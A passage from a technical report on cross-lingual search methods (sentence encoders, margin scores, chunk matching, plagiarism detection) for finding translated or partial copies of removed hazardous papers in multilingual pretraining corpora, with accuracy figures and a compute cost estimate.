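A threshold of 0.80 would accept the two unrelated protocols and reject the true translation. A threshold of 0.75 would accept the translation, but also the unrelated protocols. A margin threshold of 1.06 accepts only the translation.

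The margin score fails, however, when the unusual sentence has several versions in each language, because its neighbours are then all good translations and none stands out. Schwenk and colleagues expected this problem in a corpus of billions of sentences, so they raised k to 16 from the 4 used in an earlier project. If the other 12 neighbours in the example had an average similarity of 0.57, both averages would fall to 0.62 and the margin would rise to 1.26. The score could still miss copies of a removed document with dozens of reposts and translations, unless the developer first removed near-duplicates within each language and kept a record of them.

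The team also chose the 1.06 threshold for a different purpose, training translation systems. When they trained Hungarian-Danish systems on pairs selected at several thresholds, 1.06 gave the best translations. A developer who wants to find as many copies as possible might need a lower threshold.

Fixed thresholds can work when there are few candidates. Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues (2025), in *WebFAQ*, matched translated questions and answers only within the same website, so their approach would miss a translation on any other site. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, a language model judged about 95% of a sample of the matches to be correct translations. Even within single sites, near-duplicate questions produced so many candidates that the team had to remove the near-duplicates first.

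### Searching non-English text for FineWeb-Edu articles

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, March 2026) describes a search that comes close to what a developer would need. To get more training text for a translation system covering 1,600 languages, the team searched non-English web text for translations of English articles in FineWeb-Edu, without using web addresses to narrow the search.

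They compared individual sentences, which they encoded with OmniSONAR. They built a compressed index for each language and retrieved three neighbours for each query. The non-English text came from Common Crawl and covered more than 2,000 languages, with at most 50,000 documents in each.

The list of training data includes about 100,000 mined sentences in about 60 languages, compared with about 20 million from the non-English collection itself. This ratio of 0.5% suggests a small yield, but it is only a rough guide because the team may have searched more text than they used for training.

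The search could have missed many translations, because 50,000 documents are a tiny sample of the web for a language such as Spanish. If a removed paper had one Spanish copy, the sample would probably not include it. Alastruey and colleagues say that mining is expensive to scale up. They searched only for matches with English, and suggest that matching related languages with each other would produce more matches.

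Alastruey and colleagues judged the mined sentences by training one translation model with them and another without. The average score for translation into English rose from 42.09 to 42.16 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Some languages gained more. Greek, for example, rose from 47.4 to 48.8 in one direction. For the languages with the least data, the average into English fell from 37.71 to 37.67. These scores measure how useful the mined sentences were for training. The researchers do not report the precision or recall of the search at any resource level.

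### Accuracy in large and small languages

The closest available evidence comes from tests of the encoder. Janeiro and colleagues gave it sentences in many languages and checked whether the most similar English sentence was the correct translation. The table shows the error rates for this encoder and two older ones, SONAR and LaBSE.

| Test | OmniSONAR | SONAR | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 languages that all the tested encoders cover | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
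| The same 80 languages, with distractors | 3.0% | 9.9% | 16.6% |
| 201 languages | 0.7% | 1.4% | 10.2% |
| The same 201 languages, with distractors | 6.1% | 15.3% | 36.3% |
| 38 African languages with little data | 22.3% | 33.4% | 56.1% |
| Bible verses in 1,560 languages | 3.9% | 68.7% | 80.3% |

For widely used languages, the encoder rarely chooses the wrong sentence unless the alternatives are almost identical. It makes far more mistakes in the African languages. The Bible result looks much better, but OmniSONAR's training data included other Bible text, so that result is probably weak evidence of performance on technical text in those languages.

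All these error rates would be higher on the web. The tests with 80 and 201 languages use about a thousand sentences, but a search of a pretraining corpus has billions of candidates. The tests also always include the correct translation, so they don't measure how often an encoder would find a convincing match for a sentence that has no translation.

### What is lost when a document becomes one vector

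Searching by sentence requires many vectors. Using one vector per document reduces the number, but the two common ways of doing this both lose information.

One way to handle a document that exceeds the encoder's limit is to encode as much as fits and ignore the rest. Pasch, Petridis and Cutura (2024) did this with online job advertisements in *Multilingual De-Duplication Strategies*. Of the advertisements, 43% were longer than their English encoder's 384-token limit, and these lost 540 tokens on average. A research paper would lose far more, probably including its methods section.

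The other is to encode the document in pieces and average the vectors. Suppose a Spanish page has 20 passages, and one is an exact translation of a passage from a removed paper. If the 20 vectors are unrelated to each other, the cosine similarity between their average and the copied passage is:

1 / √20 = 0.22

Passages on the same page usually have something in common, so the real figure would differ. But one copied procedure is easy to miss on a page that is mostly about something else.

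An encoder that accepts a longer text may still produce an embedding that mostly reflects the beginning. Janeiro and colleagues tested this with transcripts in nine languages and their English translations. When they added altered English versions, for example with a sentence missing, the ending replaced or the sentences shuffled, OmniSONAR's average error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.7%. The rate with these versions included was 1.6% for French but about 17% for Arabic and Korean.

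They then trained a smaller encoder on longer passages, which reduced the average error to 2.3%. Some of the remaining errors wouldn't matter for removal, because a translation missing its last sentence is still a copy. The tests did not include the more worrying case of a hazardous passage near the end of an otherwise unrelated page.

### Matching documents passage by passage

A developer can keep more detail by matching passages first and then counting the matches. Suryanarayanan, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PRALEKHA* on English and 11 languages used in India. They collected human-translated news bulletins and radio transcripts, then added one unrelated document for every two that had a translation.

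Their method cuts each document into chunks of one to eight sentences and matches the chunks by margin score. It then scores each pair of documents:

score = 2 × matched chunks / (chunks in the first document + chunks in the second)

The table compares this with the best method that they tested for averaging sentence vectors into one vector per document.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
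| One averaged vector per document | 80% | 70% |
| Single-sentence chunks, score of at least 0.1 | 92% | 66% |
| Four-sentence chunks, score of at least 0.1 | 89% | 65% |
| Single-sentence chunks, score of at least 0.5 | 96% | 29% |

Chunk matching gave better precision but slightly lower recall. Four-sentence chunks did almost as well as single sentences with about a quarter as many vectors.

The steep fall in recall at the higher threshold is surprising, since the documents were complete translations. The matching rule may be partly responsible because it uses each chunk only once. A standard phrase can match the same phrase in another bulletin, which leaves its real translation unmatched. A removal search could let each passage match any number of others.

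The score is also low for partial copies. Suppose a removed paper has 40 chunks and a Spanish page of 100 chunks contains five of them. The score is 10 / 140, or 0.07, which is below even the lower threshold. Dividing the five matches by the paper's 40 chunks gives 12.5%, which doesn't depend on the length of the Spanish page. Even this measure could be too strict, because a single chunk may contain all the hazardous detail.

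The 92% precision would probably not hold on the web. Two thirds of the English documents in the test had a translation to find, whereas copies of removed documents would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Suryanarayanan and colleagues also warn that matching chunks takes a lot of computation for very large corpora and may miss heavily paraphrased text.

### Methods from plagiarism detection

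Software for detecting translated plagiarism has to handle partial and reworded copies. It usually runs a fast search to retrieve a few possible sources, then uses a slower program to compare their passages with the suspicious text.

Older methods were not very accurate. Ferrero, Schwab and colleagues tested five in 2017, and the best overall compared sequences of three characters. Its F1 was between 0.38 and 0.51, depending on the languages and the length of the text.

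Avetisyan, Malajyan and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection*, did much better with the following system:

1. Replace each word with a code for its most common meaning, using a multilingual thesaurus. *Water* and *agua* get the same code.
2. For each sentence in the suspicious document, retrieve the 50 reference paragraphs with the most similar codes.
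3. Compare the sentences in pairs with XLM-R, fine-tuned to decide whether one is a translation of the other.

The system can find a source only if the retrieval step passes it to XLM-R. In a trial with 316 Russian documents and 10,000 English ones, retrieval ranked the correct source first 75% of the time and in the top 50 about 90% of the time.

The team tested the whole system on 400 documents in each of five languages. The documents contained passages copied from a collection of 120,000 English texts. In most documents, these passages made up 20% to 50% of the text.

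| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 90% | 86% |
| French | 88% | 81% |
| Russian | 81% | 82% |
| Armenian | 72% | 73% |
| German | 71% | 64% |

The team suspects that long compound words caused the poor German results. The system seems able to handle at least some scientific text, since its F1 on a separate set of English and French conference papers was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for an earlier method.

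These results are encouraging for partial copies, but a pretraining corpus has tens of thousands of times as many documents as this collection. The thesaurus may also lack specialised terms. A developer could replace it with a newer encoder such as OmniSONAR and keep the second step, but would need to test the combination.

### Deduplication across languages

The FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 pipelines remove duplicates only within each language. Schwenk and colleagues did the same before searching for translations. It is unclear whether the developers of any pretraining corpus deduplicate across languages.

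Pasch and colleagues did so for a much smaller collection, about 112,000 job advertisements in 24 languages, as part of a competition run by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. They had to find advertisements for the same job, including translated and reworded ones. They compared two approaches:

| Approach | F1 for translated and reworded duplicates | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual encoder | 0.60 | 1 hour |
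| Translation into English, then an English encoder | 0.82 | 9 hours |

Extra rules based on details such as the company and location raised the second result to 0.89. The encoders partly explain the gap, because the multilingual one dates from 2019 and was particularly weak in less widely used languages. A current multilingual encoder might close much of it. The result still suggests that a developer who has already translated a corpus should try comparing the translations' embeddings as well as their wording.

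### Using the removed documents as queries

Removing the copies only requires finding pairs that include a removed document, so the removed documents are used as queries and the rest of the corpus as the index.

A developer with 100,000 removed papers has few enough English passages to search for each one in every other language. Schwenk and colleagues had 8.7 billion English sentences, too many to look up one by one in the German index, so they searched in the opposite direction, looking up each German sentence among the English ones.

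The search works only if the developer has kept the removed papers. Alastruey and colleagues could not have found translations of a paper that a hazard filter had already removed from FineWeb-Edu.

A removal search should return every match above a similarity threshold rather than a fixed number of neighbours. Pasch and colleagues retrieved 100 neighbours for each advertisement. For 881 advertisements, all 100 were close enough to count as duplicates, so there were probably more that the search did not return. A limit of three neighbours, as in the FineWeb-Edu search, could leave most copies of a popular document in the corpus.

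### An estimate of the cost

Suppose the non-English part of a corpus has 11 billion documents and 13 trillion tokens, about as many tokens as the non-English part of HPLT 3.0. The estimates below use the common rule that a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token when running and about six when training.

| Task | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the text with a 0.5-billion-parameter encoder | 2 × 0.5 billion × 13 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² operations |
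| Train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same text | 6 × 6.9 billion × 13 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ operations |
| Store one vector per document, at two bytes a number | 11 billion × 1,024 × 2 | about 22 terabytes |
| Compare every vector with those of 100,000 removed documents | 100,000 × 11 billion × 2,048 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations |

Encoding would therefore take about 2.4% as much computation as training a model the size of those in the Deep Ignorance experiment on the same text. If a graphics processor performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the job would take about 9,000 processor-hours, or $18,000 at $2 an hour. The real cost would probably be higher, because processors rarely run at full efficiency, but still far below the cost of translating the corpus.

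An encoder of this size can be nearly as accurate as a larger one. Janeiro and colleagues made a version of OmniSONAR with 511 million parameters. Its error rate with distractors across 201 languages was 6.6%, compared with 6.1% for the full 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Comparing the vectors adds almost no computation, so the developer could skip the approximate search and compare every pair exactly. Comparing passages takes more computation and storage. The corpus has 130 billion passages of 100 tokens each, and their vectors would take up about 266 terabytes, or about 8 terabytes with the compression used for CCMatrix. If each of the 100,000 removed papers has 50 passages, an exact comparison takes about a tenth as much computation as the encoding. For 13 million removed documents of the same length, it would take about 13 times as much as the encoding, so approximate search would be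 worthwhile.

### Harmless papers on the same subject

Two papers about growing the same bacterium with the same equipment have similar vectors even if neither copies the other. One may contain a hazardous method that the other leaves out. A search for copies of the hazardous paper could easily return the other one, along with textbook chapters and news reports on the same subject.

Pasch and colleagues' multilingual encoder matched a Lithuanian advertisement for a shift manager with one for a production worker and quality controller. The jobs are related, but the advertisements are not duplicates.

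Closely related sentences also reduced the plagiarism detector's precision. Avetisyan and colleagues found that XLM-R had 93% precision on English and Russian sentences when the non-matching pairs were ordinary ones. On sentences that were close in meaning, its precision was between 70% and 74% across five languages. Recall stayed at about 90%, so the model still found most true matches but also accepted many false ones.

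Even a few such errors per removed document would produce many false matches. If a search for copies of 100,000 removed papers found 10,000 true copies and one harmless page per paper, its precision would be about 9%.

Requiring several passages to match in roughly the same order would help distinguish translations from other papers on the same subject. A translation should follow its original step by step, while another paper might share only a sentence about washing the cells. The developer could then compare quantities, catalogue numbers and references, which is much more informative for a short list of candidates than for a whole corpus. Short excerpts would remain difficult to identify because they may have only one matching passage and no references.

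A page that matches a removed document in subject but is not a copy may still be hazardous. The developer could translate only these pages and run the English hazard filter on them. Translating a few million pages would cost far less than translating billions.
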